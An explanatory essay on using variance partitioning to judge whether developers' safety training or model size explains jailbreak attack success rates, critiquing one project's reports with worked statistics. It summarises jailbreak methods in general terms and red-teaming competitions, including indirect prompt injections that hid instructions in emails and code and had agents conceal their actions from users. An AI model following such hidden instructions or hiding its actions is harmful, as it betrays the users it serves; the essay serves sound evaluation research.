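# Can variance partitioning tell us whether training or scale causes AI safety behaviour?

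## How variance shares are computed for jailbreak tests

Variance partitioning divides the variation in an outcome among the factors associated with it. Some AI safety analysts apply it to jailbreak tests of language models. They take models from many developers, attack each one with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and record how often the attacks work. Then they compute how much of the variation in attack success between models is associated with the developer and how much with the model's size. Failure First's *Safety Training Return on Investment* reports shares of 65.3% for the developer and 1.1% for size.

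Whether percentages like these measure how much safety training and size matter depends on both the arithmetic and its inputs.

### From an attack to a success rate

In the first stage of building a large language model, pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, and nothing in this stage aims specifically at refusing harmful requests. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the narrower term "safety fine-tuning" for training a pre-trained model on additional data to make it safer.

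The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of government testing, also lists other safeguards that developers use: monitors that catch harmful output before the user sees it, and systems that detect and ban malicious users. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round such safeguards. It may put the request into an unusual encoding, or add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". The Institute has found jailbreaks that work across a range of malicious requests for every system it has tested, so testers care much more about how easily a model can be jailbroken than about whether it can be.

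Jailbreak tests usually measure the attack success rate (ASR). A tester applies a jailbreak method to each harmful request in a list and sends the resulting prompts to the model. A judge then marks each response as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. If 30 of 200 requests succeed, the ASR is 15%.

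Two attack success rates (ASRs) can count different things, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Some testers draw one response per request, while others draw many and count a success if any of them is harmful. If a request succeeds once in a hundred tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, the number used in one published attack, is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat had a published ASR of 31% on 160 unmodified requests, with one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% from the same model and requests by drawing 50 responses to each at a high randomness setting, though with a somewhat different judge. Some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

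The judge is a further source of trouble. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the fraction of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the fraction of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, for one response per request,

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models with the same true ASR, 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failed ones, that model's measured ASR is 60%. If the corresponding figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, its measured ASR is 46%. Partitioning the variance in the measured ASRs would attribute this 14-point gap to the models or their developers, even though the judge's errors caused all of it.

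Errors of that size are realistic. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier built for the job identified 97% of the harmful responses, while three general chat models identified between 6% and 65%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent ASR of 100% when responses were checked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Judges probably do better in everyday use, because people labelled only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. However, the errors varied with the model under attack, which can distort comparisons between developers. *Jailbreaks Are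 Global or Regional?* (2026) therefore recommends that testers publish the judge's error rates separately for each model.

### What counts as scale

Scale means a model's size, usually measured by its parameter count. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Researchers also use "scale" to mean the amount of training data or computation, both of which tend to grow with the parameter count.

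Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only some of the blocks for each piece of text. Its active parameters, the ones it uses at any one step, are therefore fewer than its total parameters. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion total parameters and about 37 billion active ones. Failure First uses the total. Analysts usually put model size on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts as one unit, so using the total instead of the active count moves DeepSeek R1 up by slightly more than four units.

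### Splitting the variation

Suppose an analyst has one ASR for each of several models and wants to know how far the differences go with the developer. Write y for a model's ASR, m for the mean ASR of all models from the same developer, and M for the mean of all the models together. Then for every model

y − M = (m − M) + (y − m).

The model's distance from the overall mean is its developer's distance from the overall mean, plus its own distance from its developer's mean. Squaring both sides and adding up over all the models gives

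Σ(y − M)² = Σ(m − M)² + Σ(y − m)².

Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(m − M)(y − m), which sums to zero. For each developer, m − M is constant, and the distances y − m add up to zero because m is the mean of that developer's y values. The left-hand side is the total sum of squares, and the right-hand side is the between-group sum of squares plus the within-group sum of squares.

The statistician Ronald Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, called this a "purely algebraic identity", true for any data. It would also hold if models were grouped by the first letter of their names.

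Eta-squared (η²) is the between-group sum of squares divided by the total. It is 0 if all developers have the same mean ASR, and 1 if each developer's models all have identical ASRs while the developers' means differ. For a quantity such as size, the analyst normally fits the straight line that minimises the sum of squared errors. The line's prediction p replaces the developer's mean, and R-squared (R²) is Σ(p − M)² divided by the same total. Both are variance shares, which are fractions of the variation in this set of ASRs that are statistically associated with a factor.

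A small invented example shows both calculations. Developers A, B and C have each released two models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Doublings from 16 billion | ASR (%) | Developer's mean | Line's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | −2 | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A2 | 16 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| B1 | 8 | −1 | 35 | 30 | 27 |
| B2 | 32 | 1 | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| C1 | 16 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| C2 | 64 | 2 | 40 | 45 | 36 |

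The overall mean is 30. The models' scores differ from it by −10, −20, 5, −5, 20 and 10 points, so the total sum of squares is 100 + 400 + 25 + 25 + 400 + 100 = 1,050. The developers' means differ from the overall mean by −15, 0 and 15 points, and each applies to two models, so the between-group sum is 2 × (225 + 0 + 225) = 900. Every model is 5 points from its developer's mean, so the within-group sum is 6 × 25 = 150, and the two parts add up to the total of 1,050. Eta-squared for the developer is 900/1,050, or 85.7%.

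To fit the line, we multiply each model's doublings by the distance of its ASR from the mean and add the products, which gives 20 + 0 − 5 − 5 + 0 + 20 = 30. We then divide by the sum of the squared doublings, which is 10, so the fitted ASR rises by 3 points per doubling. The predictions lie −6, 0, −3, 3, 0 and 6 points from the mean. Their squares add up to 90, so R-squared for size is 90/1,050, or 8.6%. The developer's share is ten times as large.

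Yet each developer's larger model has a lower ASR than its smaller one, by 10 points for two doublings in size. The fitted line rises only because the developer with the highest ASRs also has the largest models. Fitting developer and size together, with a separate starting level for each developer and a drop of 5 points per doubling, reproduces all six ASRs exactly. Size has a share of 8.6% on its own but 14.3% when added after developer, which is all the variation that developer leaves unexplained. Because the shares overlap, subtracting the separately computed shares for developer and size from 100% does not give the unexplained variation.

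Some analysts instead report partial eta-squared, which divides a factor's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual, leaving the other factors out of the denominator. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) uses it for safety scores. Among models with their safety training intact, the identity of the model under test has a partial share of 0.859, and the model that conducts the test and the judge have partial shares of at least 0.25 each, so the three shares add up to more than 100%. In the invented example, the residual is zero once both factors are in the fit, so developer and size would each have a partial share of 100%.

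The two ordinary shares also differ in their degrees of freedom. A factor's degrees of freedom are the number of independent quantities fitted for it: a factor with k categories has k − 1, so three developers have two, and the slope of a straight line has one. Treating size as five categories (4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 billion) would give it four and raise its share of the same six ASRs from 8.6% to 23.8%. Switching from a line to categories can never lower the share, because category means fit the data at least as closely as any line through the same categories. In one of Fisher's examples, on the number of eye facets in fruit flies at nine temperatures, treating the temperatures as categories accounts for 76% of the total sum of squares and a straight line accounts for 74%. Fisher thought eta-squared was of very little use as a description because it depends on how many categories the investigator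 happens to use, and later statisticians devised corrected versions.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The invented example has no interaction, because a doubling goes with the same 5-point drop at every developer. It would have one if C's larger model had the higher ASR. Interactions can account for a sizeable share of the variance in real safety data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) partitions the variance of ratings in AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models' answers are safe. Differences between judges account for 43.8% of the variance. The interaction between judge and item, meaning that some judges are stricter than others on particular answers, accounts for another 16.7%.

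### Prediction, spread and cause

People use variance shares to answer at least three questions, and a percentage that is a good answer to one can be irrelevant to another.

The variance share does show which factor better predicts ASR in this sample. Guessing 30% for every model in the table gives a typical error of about 13 points. Knowing the developer reduces that error to 5 points, while knowing only the size and using the fitted line reduces it to 12.6. These predictions are for the same ASRs used in the calculation, which are easier to predict than the next model's.

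A factor's share depends on how widely the factor varies among the models chosen for the test, as well as on how closely ASR follows it. If the sample contained only A2 and C1, which both have 16 billion parameters, the share for size would have to be zero because size would not vary. Likewise, the share for developer would have to be zero if all the models came from one developer. The spreads of the two factors are also hard to compare. The sizes in the table span four doublings, but there is no unit for how much the three developers differ in safety training, and the example includes no measurement of it.

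The causal question is how ASR would change if somebody changed a factor. This is the question that matters to a developer deciding where to spend money or a regulator deciding what to require. It concerns models that may not exist, such as A1 with four times the parameters and the same safety training, or C1 at its present size with A's safety training. The table cannot answer it, because the six ASRs and both shares would be the same if size itself lowered ASR by 5 points per doubling, or if size had no effect and all three developers gave their larger models more safety training.

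The method's vocabulary makes it easy to mistake prediction for causation. Fisher introduced the analysis of variance as separating the variance "ascribable to one group of causes" from the rest. But in the field trials he recommended, the experimenter shuffled cards to decide which strip of land got which treatment, so the treatments could match soil fertility only by chance. Developers don't assign size or safety training to commercial models at random, so a variance share for either one doesn't establish that it caused the behaviour.

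Analysts still give causal answers. The UK AI Security Institute reports an R-squared of 0.097 between models' capability, measured by a science test, and their robustness to attack. It judges that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on developers' effort, and it can also draw on its own experience of attacking these systems. Failure First makes a stronger claim from the variance shares alone, calling 65.3% against 1.1% the strongest quantitative evidence that investment in safety training, not scale, determines resistance to jailbreaks. That could be right, but whether the two percentages support it depends on which models were in the sample and what else differed between their developers.

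## A published comparison of developer and model size

Failure First is a research practice that attacks AI systems, especially robots, to see how they fail. It keeps a database of attack prompts and graded responses, and publishes numbered reports on its findings. The figures of 65.3% and 1.1% come from Report #164. Before that report, the project already listed it as an established finding that investment in safety training matters more than scale. It had based this on Report #50, which compared groups of developers but did not partition the variance. Report #164 was meant to supply the variance figures.

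### Report #164

Failure First started with models that had a known parameter count and at least 20 graded responses. It left out models altered to stop refusing, other community modifications, and an uncensored version of IBM's Granite with an ASR of 100%. The remaining 21 models range from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. The project assigned them to 12 "providers", its word for developers.

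A language model graded each response as compliance, partial compliance, refusal or "hallucination refusal", which is worded as a refusal but contains the harmful content. Report #164 uses the strict attack success rate (ASR), the share of all graded responses that fully comply. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), the project's annual report, gives a strict ASR of 27.2% over 4,463 results. Counting partial compliance raises the rate to 43.5%, and also counting hallucination refusals raises it to 55.3%.

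The regression of strict ASR on size gave

ASR = 0.272 − 0.006 × log₂(parameters in billions).

Predicted ASR falls by 0.6 percentage points with each doubling in model size, from 27.0% for the smallest model to 21.6% for the largest. The p-value is 0.64, which means that if size had no relation to ASR, 64% of samples like this one would still show a slope at least this steep, up or down.

That is weak evidence for a flat line. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points per doubling to a rise of about 2. There are nine doublings between the smallest and largest models, so a fall of 3 points per doubling would total 27 points. Failure First itself estimates that it would need 60 or more models to detect an effect of 2 to 3 points per doubling.

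The project calls developer identity 57.5 times more predictive than size, which is the developer's eta-squared divided by the unrounded R-squared for size. It gives no p-value for the developer's share, although 12 categories spread over 21 models would produce a large share by chance. It also subtracts both shares from 100% to get a remaining variance of 33.6%, which assumes that the shares do not overlap.

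Failure First then subtracted the line's prediction from each model's ASR and averaged these residuals by developer, giving more weight to models with more graded responses. Google's models averaged 16.3 points below the line, Anthropic's 13.8 points below, and Nvidia's 13.9 points above. The other six names with at least 50 results (one of which, Ollama, is software for running models) ranged from −3.1 for Mistral to +8.4 for DeepSeek. The line is almost flat, so adjusting for size changes little, and the residuals mostly reflect each developer's ASR.

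The project labels developers more than 10 points below the line "over-invested" in safety and those more than 10 points above it "under-invested", but it has no data on what they invested. In a blog post about the report, Failure First treats the developer's name as a proxy for everything a company does apart from adding parameters. That includes safety training, but also red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) and decisions about how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

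The project's main conclusion is that investment in safety training, not scale, determines resistance. It also reports no evidence of diminishing returns to safety training, because ASR is flat against model size. This second conclusion doesn't follow, because testing for diminishing returns requires comparing ASR with the amount of safety training, which nobody measured.

Based on this result, the blog post advises buyers to ask how a developer trains for safety rather than choose a model by its parameter count. It also suggests allowing for a 4.3-fold difference in risk between developers, because Anthropic's models had a mean ASR of 9.0% and Nvidia's had a mean of 38.8%.

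Failure First lists several caveats. Xiaomi and Qwen have only 21 results each. DeepSeek R1's size depends on which parameters are counted. Two non-flagship models raise OpenAI's average. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 0%, probably because it could not follow the attack prompts, so its score may not be due to safety training at all. ASR falls as models get larger at OpenAI, but not at Mistral or Nvidia.

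The most serious caveat is that different developers' models faced partly different prompts. Uneven prompts can themselves enlarge the 65.3% share, so its size is not good evidence against this explanation, although the blog post argues that a share this large makes it unlikely that prompts alone produced the result. Wedd sorts the database's prompts into families by technique, and among families with at least 100 results, the strict ASR ranges from 0.7% to 26.4%. Two equally robust models could therefore score 20 points apart if one faced mostly prompts from the weakest family and the other mostly prompts from the strongest.

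### Two later estimates

The project has since produced two much lower figures for the developer's share. The first comes from Report #227, described in a Failure First blog post, which covered 2,768 results from 15 providers and used the broad ASR, which counts partial compliance as a success. Eta-squared for the developer was 0.295, with a p-value of 0.290, so if developer labels were unrelated to ASR, a share at least this large would occur 29% of the time. Across 24 models of known size, the correlation between parameter count and ASR was −0.140, so size explains about 2% of the variance. Failure First summarises the result as the developer explaining 15 times more variance than size. It lists the p-value under limitations and attributes it to large differences between models from the same developer and to limited degrees of freedom.

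The second figure comes from Report #231, of which Failure First has published only a summary. It covers 5,969 results from 42 models, which is the whole database except for a series of models whose refusals were deliberately removed. In this data, the developer explains 6.6% of the variance between models, and models from the same developer differ by 20 to 40 points.

| | Report #164 | Report #227 | Report #231 |
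|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 21 | 24 for the size correlation | 42 |
| Providers | 12 | 15 | not stated |
| Outcome | strict ASR | broad ASR | ASR, definition not stated |
| Measure for developer | eta-squared | eta-squared | intraclass correlation |
| Developer's share | 65.3% | 29.5% (p = 0.290) | 6.6% |
| Size's share | 1.1% | about 2% | not stated |

The samples and outcomes clearly differ. For example, Nvidia's mean strict ASR in Report #164 is 38.8%, but Wedd later gives its broad ASR as 38.5%. Counting partial compliance can only add successes, so the lower figure must reflect different results or a different way of averaging them. Nvidia also moves from the least resistant developer with at least 50 results to the middle of the ranking, behind Liquid at 61.1% and DeepSeek at 55.7%.

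The largest difference, however, may be in the measure. Eta-squared describes the models in the sample, while the intraclass correlation (ICC) is an estimate for the wider population of models and developers. Suppose developers' typical ASRs vary with variance σ²_b, and models vary around their own developer's typical ASR with variance σ²_w. Then

ICC = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w).

This is also the expected correlation between two models from the same developer. It is 0 if they are no more alike than models from different developers, and 1 if they are identical.

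To estimate it, we divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. Call the result B between developers and W within them. Even if developers had no effect, B would be about as large as W, because averages of a few models differ by luck. The estimate therefore subtracts W. With n models per developer, it is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (n − 1)W).

In the invented example with three developers and six models, B is 900/2 = 450 and W is 150/3 = 50, so the ICC is 400/500 = 0.80. Eta-squared for the same data was 0.857. The two values are fairly close in this example because the developers differ so much.

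They are much further apart in Report #164. If each of its 21 models counted once, the ratio of B to W is (0.653/11)/(0.347/9), or 1.54. The number of models per developer averages 1.75 at most, so the formula gives an ICC of 0.24 to 0.27, depending on how the models were divided among the developers. The method of Report #231 would therefore give about 25% on the same data that gave 65.3%. This difference in method accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the two reports, before any difference in models, prompts or grading.

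The 6.6% estimate is uncertain. The summary of Report #231 gives no confidence interval, but if the 42 models came from 15 developers in roughly equal groups, the standard error would be about 18 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be 25%. Report #231 therefore doesn't show that developers hardly matter, and it may not contradict Report #164 once both use the same measure. It does undermine the claim that the developer's share has been established at about two-thirds.

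In Report #227, Failure First also checked whether pairs of models failed on the same prompts, using the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. The coefficient averaged 0.262 for models from the same developer and 0.124 for models from different developers, which suggests that a developer's models share weaknesses. They may also share pre-training data and architecture, so this doesn't show that safety training is the cause. Some pairs of developers had fewer than 30 prompts in common, and one pair of Nvidia models had a slightly negative coefficient.

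### The project's continuing conclusion

The headline claim has not changed despite the lower estimates. Wedd's annual report, published in March 2026, lists "Your provider matters more than your model" among its five main findings. It says the spread in broad ASR between Anthropic (11.0%) and Liquid (61.1%) dwarfs the effect of size, which it reports as a correlation of −0.140. But a gap between the two most extreme developers and a correlation across all models are in different units, so their sizes cannot be compared. Failure First's About page also calls developers' investment in safety the primary determinant of resistance. It gives Anthropic's ASR as 3.7%, less than half the figure in Report #164.

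Wedd has better evidence that training matters in a part of the annual report that doesn't depend on variance shares. Meta's own versions of its Llama models had broad ASRs between 25% and 65%, whereas every version fine-tuned by someone else had 100%. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the parameter count, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison shows that later training can remove a model's refusals, but not how much further safety training would improve them. Report #164 had also left out such fine-tuned models.

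Another Failure First report, *The Capability-Safety Transition Zone* (Report #179), looks at size in more detail by grouping 44 models into eight size bands. Strict ASR shows no clear trend across the bands: it is 36.3% below 2 billion parameters, 18.0% between 2 and 3 billion, 35.3% between 7 and 12 billion, and 41.7% above 200 billion. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of size. A single Llama model supplied 241 of the 250 results in the second band, and DeepSeek R1 supplied 148 of the 156 in the last. The analysis also used keyword matching for results that had no language-model grade, and in this database the two methods agree little better than chance. Song and Jones (2026), writing for the project, say that when keyword matching gives a model an ASR of 80%, the language-model figure is typically 30 to 60 points lower.

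Report #179 recommends that the project continue to cite safety training as more important than scale, but it lists as limitations that the data are observational and that the models differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning as well as size. For a proper test, it suggests giving several sizes of one model family identical safety training. Song and Jones also caution that an ASR in the project's public catalogue of models measures how often a model complied with these particular prompts, and that a high one "is not a verdict on the lab". They warn that one model can appear under three different names, which would distort any average taken before the names were matched.

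### Similar conclusions elsewhere

*HarmBench* (2024), an older benchmark of automated attacks, infers that training data and procedures matter far more than model size. Failure First draws almost the same conclusion, but from a weaker comparison. *HarmBench* tested 33 models in all. To study size, it compared smaller and larger models within six families, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using four attack methods. ASR hardly changed with size within a family but differed a great deal between families. Against one attack, for example, the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama 2 Chat had ASRs of 31.8% and 30.2%.

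Comparing models within families removes many of the differences that complicate Report #164, since models in a family usually have similar training. The comparison supports the claim about size better than the claim about training, because families differ in much besides their safety training. The sizes also span only a little over three doublings. The one exception was requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where the largest models had higher ASRs. *HarmBench* attributes this to smaller models being unable to reproduce the text. For other requests, it counted even incompetent attempts as successes so that ability would not affect the measurement.

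More recent evidence comes from two public competitions to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, for example by leaking private data. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. They found limited correlation between robustness and model size, capability or the amount of computation a model uses when answering.

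The paper plots capability rather than size, measuring it by GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. On size, it cites GPT-4.5, which it describes as an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust. It also notes that o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. OpenAI built all four models, so the difference between o3-mini and o4-mini is as much evidence against developer as an explanation as it is against capability.

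The UK AI Security Institute's R-squared of 0.097 comes from this same competition, so it isn't separate confirmation. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, describes the graph's trend as mildly positive, meaning that more capable models tend to be a bit more robust.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second competition, which had 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. The organisers worked with several developers and with the UK and US government institutes. Attackers hid instructions in material such as emails and code, and in nearly every scenario the agent also had to conceal what it had done from the user. Following hidden instructions is a different behaviour from answering a harmful request. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus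 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their correlation with GPQA scores was −0.31 (p = 0.3).

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness seems to depend more on a model's family and training recipe than on its raw capability. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which is consistent with a strong relationship or with none. An R-squared of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of magnitude 0.31, so both competitions found the same modest tendency for more capable models to be more robust. The order is the same within the Claude family, where the most capable model is the most robust.

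The paper's main example of similar capability with different robustness is also weaker than it looks, because the two models were not tested on the same scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but their attack success rates are 8.5% and 4.8%. Much of Gemini's rate comes from scenarios in which the agent operates a computer through screenshots, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time. Kimi K2 cannot process images, so it was not tested on them.

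The Institute's strongest argument that developers' effort matters comes from its own attacks rather than from correlations. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Model size is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. Davies credits the companies' targeted investment, some of which goes into separate systems that monitor the conversation rather than into safety training. The subject of the requests may also contribute, since the Institute notes that misuse with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to block without hindering ordinary users.

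## Why a factor with many categories explains variance by chance

Report #164 fits 21 attack success rates (ASRs) using one slope for model size and a separate mean for each of 12 developers, so each mean covers fewer than two models on average. Twelve means can fit chance variation in 21 numbers much more closely than a straight line can, so developer would probably explain more of the variance than size even if neither factor had anything to do with jailbreaks.

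### What meaningless labels explain

In the invented example, six models have ASRs of 10, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 50%, and each of the three developers has two models. There are 15 ways to split the six models into pairs. The pairing in the example (10 with 20, 25 with 35, 40 with 50) has the highest eta-squared, 85.7%. Pairing 10 with 50, 20 with 40 and 25 with 35 gives zero, because every pair averages 30%. Eta-squared averages exactly 40% over all 15 pairings, so developers' names assigned to the models at random would, on average, account for 40% of the variance.

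The same average follows for any number of models and labels. Write T for the total sum of squares, n for the number of models and k for the number of developers, and suppose one developer has n_j models. If the labels are meaningless, those n_j models are a random draw from the n. The mean of such a draw misses the overall mean by luck, and the expected square of the miss is

[T/(n − 1)] × (1/n_j) × (1 − n_j/n).

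The between-group sum of squares counts this once for each of the developer's models. Multiplying by n_j leaves [T/(n − 1)] × (1 − n_j/n). When we add this up over all the developers, the ones sum to k and the fractions n_j/n sum to 1, which gives T(k − 1)/(n − 1). Dividing by T,

expected eta-squared = (k − 1)/(n − 1).

In the invented example this is 2/5, which matches the 40% found by counting. The result holds for any distribution of ASRs, however unevenly the models are divided among the developers.

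With 12 developers and 21 models, the developer factor is expected to explain 11/20, or 55%, of the variance by chance alone. A straight line, which adds only one slope, is expected to explain 1/20, or 5%, so the developer factor's expected share is 11 times as large.

When a developer has only one model, the developer's mean is that model's own ASR, so the fit is perfect whatever the ASR is. By the formula above, each single-model developer adds 4.8 percentage points to the expected share in a sample of 21. A developer with three models adds slightly less, 4.3 points, and its mean has to fit three ASRs instead of one.

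At least five of the 12 developers have only one model in the sample of 21. Failure First lists three model sizes each for OpenAI and Nvidia, which leaves at most 15 models for the other ten developers. Xiaomi and Qwen must be among those with one model, because each has 21 graded responses and the project required at least 20 per model. For a model with a true ASR near the sample's average of about 27%, 21 responses give a standard error of about 10 points. When a developer has only one model, eta-squared counts all of that sampling error as a difference between developers.

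### How far chance can reach

To judge 65.3% against an expectation of 55%, we also need to know how much the chance share varies. Suppose the ASRs are normally distributed with the same mean and spread for every developer. Then, as Soch (2025) proves in *Distribution under null hypothesis*, the share follows a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The proof is for R-squared in a regression, but fitting k group means is a regression with k coefficients, so it covers eta-squared too:

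eta-squared ~ Beta((k − 1)/2, (n − k)/2).

For Report #164 this is Beta(5.5, 4.5). Its variance comes from the formula that Soch derives in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis*:

2(k − 1)(n − k) / [(n + 1)(n − 1)²] = 198/8,800 = 0.0225.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.15, so the published share is about 0.7 standard deviations above the average for meaningless labels. In 95% of data sets of this shape that contain only noise, the developer's share would lie between 25% and 83%.

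The F test is the usual way to turn this comparison into a p-value. It uses F, the same ratio of B (between developers) to W (within them) that goes into the intraclass correlation. For Report #164, F is 1.54. In terms of eta-squared,

F = [η²/(k − 1)] / [(1 − η²)/(n − k)].

With 11 and 9 degrees of freedom, noise alone produces an F of 1.54 or more about 26% of the time. The share of variance explained by developer would have to exceed 79% to reach the conventional threshold of p < 0.05.

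The headline ratio of 57.5 is no more unusual. It is one noisy number divided by another that is close to zero, and such ratios easily become very large. Size's share of 1.1% is below the 5% that a line fitted to pure noise would explain on average, and a share of 5% would have made the ratio 13. If both factors are pure noise and their shares are independent, half of all data sets give a ratio above about 22, and about a third give 57.5 or more. The two shares aren't really independent, since both come from the same ASRs, but the proportion of data sets giving 57.5 or more stays at about a third whether the differences in size lie entirely between developers or entirely within them.

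These probabilities are approximate because ASRs vary more among some developers' models than others, while the F test assumes equal variance. OpenAI's three model sizes have ASRs of 51.7%, 40.7% and 15.3%, while Nvidia's range only from 35.9% to 40.8%. The number of graded responses also varies, so some ASRs are much less precise than others.

### Testing by shuffling

A permutation test does not assume normality because it builds the chance distribution from the data. *How do my distributions differ?* traces the idea to Fisher's work in the 1930s and notes that it is particularly useful for small samples.

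For Report #164, an analyst would compute eta-squared with the real labels, then shuffle the 21 developer labels among the 21 ASRs, with each label appearing as often as before, and compute it again. Repeating the shuffle perhaps 10,000 times shows which values of eta-squared these ASRs produce when the labels are assigned at random. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles whose eta-squared is at least as large as the real one, usually with the real arrangement counted as one of the shuffles. Using F instead gives the same p-value, because the total sum of squares is fixed, so F rises whenever eta-squared does. *Further perceptions of probability*, a psychology study whose data were far from normal, used F with a million shuffles.

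Six models can be split into three pairs in only 15 ways, so the permutation test can use every pairing instead of random shuffles. In the invented example, the real labels explain the highest share of variance of all 15, so the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, the smallest possible with three pairs. The F test gives 0.054. With so few models, even an eta-squared of 86% can therefore not be significant at the 0.05 level.

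The analyst could test the 57.5 ratio in the same way, by shuffling the ASRs among the models while keeping each model's size and developer fixed. This accounts for any overlap between size and developer, which the calculation with independent shares leaves out.

### Corrected shares

Statisticians have known since at least the 1930s that eta-squared overestimates the effect in the wider population, and they have proposed several corrections (Kroes and Finley, 2023, *Demystifying Omega Squared*).

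Epsilon-squared replaces each sum of squares with the sum of squares per degree of freedom. With W again standing for the within-group value,

ε² = 1 − W / [T/(n − 1)] = η² − [(k − 1)/(n − k)] × (1 − η²).

In regression, the same quantity goes by the name adjusted R-squared. Omega-squared subtracts the same amount of noise from the between-group sum of squares but divides by a slightly larger total:

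ω² = [between-group sum of squares − (k − 1)W] / (T + W) = (k − 1)(F − 1) / [(k − 1)(F − 1) + n].

Applied to Report #164, the formulas give these results:

| | Developer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.653 | 0.011 |
| Degrees of freedom | 11 | 1 |
| Expected share if the factor is meaningless | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| F | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| p-value | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Share needed for p < 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
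| Epsilon-squared, or adjusted R-squared | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Omega-squared | 0.22 | −0.04 |

After the correction, the developer's share of the variance is still larger than size's, but it has fallen by about two-thirds. The ratio of the corrected shares would be meaningless because one of them is negative.

A true share of variance can't be negative, but the corrected estimate is negative whenever eta-squared is below (k − 1)/(n − 1), which happens about half the time when the labels are meaningless. Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, recommends reporting the negative number rather than replacing it with zero, even though zero is then the most plausible true value. Okada simulated a million data sets for each of several conditions. With 20 cases in four groups and a true share of 1%, the corrected estimate was negative in 55% of the data sets. Replacing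 those values with zero raised the average estimate to almost 6%, restoring much of the bias that the correction had removed.

The corrections are imperfect. In *Bias Correction for Eta Squared in One-Way ANOVA*, Liu (2022) simulated four groups of five observations, with a factor that truly explained 2.2% of the variance. On average, eta-squared was about 13 percentage points too high and epsilon-squared about 2.5 points too low. These figures are rough because Liu used only 30 data sets per condition. In *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?*, Okada (2013) used a million data sets per condition and found that epsilon-squared had the least bias and omega-squared the smallest typical error. Eta-squared varied least from sample to sample, but its average differed from the true value.

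Liu prefers to estimate the bias by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data with replacement and measuring how far eta-squared rises above its original value. Unlike the other corrections, bootstrapping doesn't implicitly assume normality. It would help little with Report #164, because resampling within a developer that has only one model always returns that model.

The intraclass correlation, about 0.25 for these data, is the simplest random-effects estimate, which treats the 12 developers as a sample from a larger population. It agrees closely with epsilon-squared and omega-squared because all three subtract W. Software that fits random-effects models normally returns zero instead of a negative variance. *Fixed or random?*, a simulation study, found that the estimated variance between groups was biased towards zero with fewer than five groups and reasonably stable with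 five or more. Report #164 has 12 groups, but so few models in each that the estimate is still unreliable. If developers' true share of the variance were 25%, a sample with the same group sizes would give an estimate of zero or below about a quarter of the time.

The data in Report #164 are also compatible with very large differences between developers. If we treat every developer as having 1.75 models, the average in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the intraclass correlation runs from zero to about 72%. A p-value of 0.26 is therefore no evidence that developers are alike. Even if developers accounted for half of the variance, a sample like this one would reach p < 0.05 only about 40% of the time. Kroes and Finley make the general point that a large effect without statistical significance may mean the study was too small, and Report #164 fits that description.

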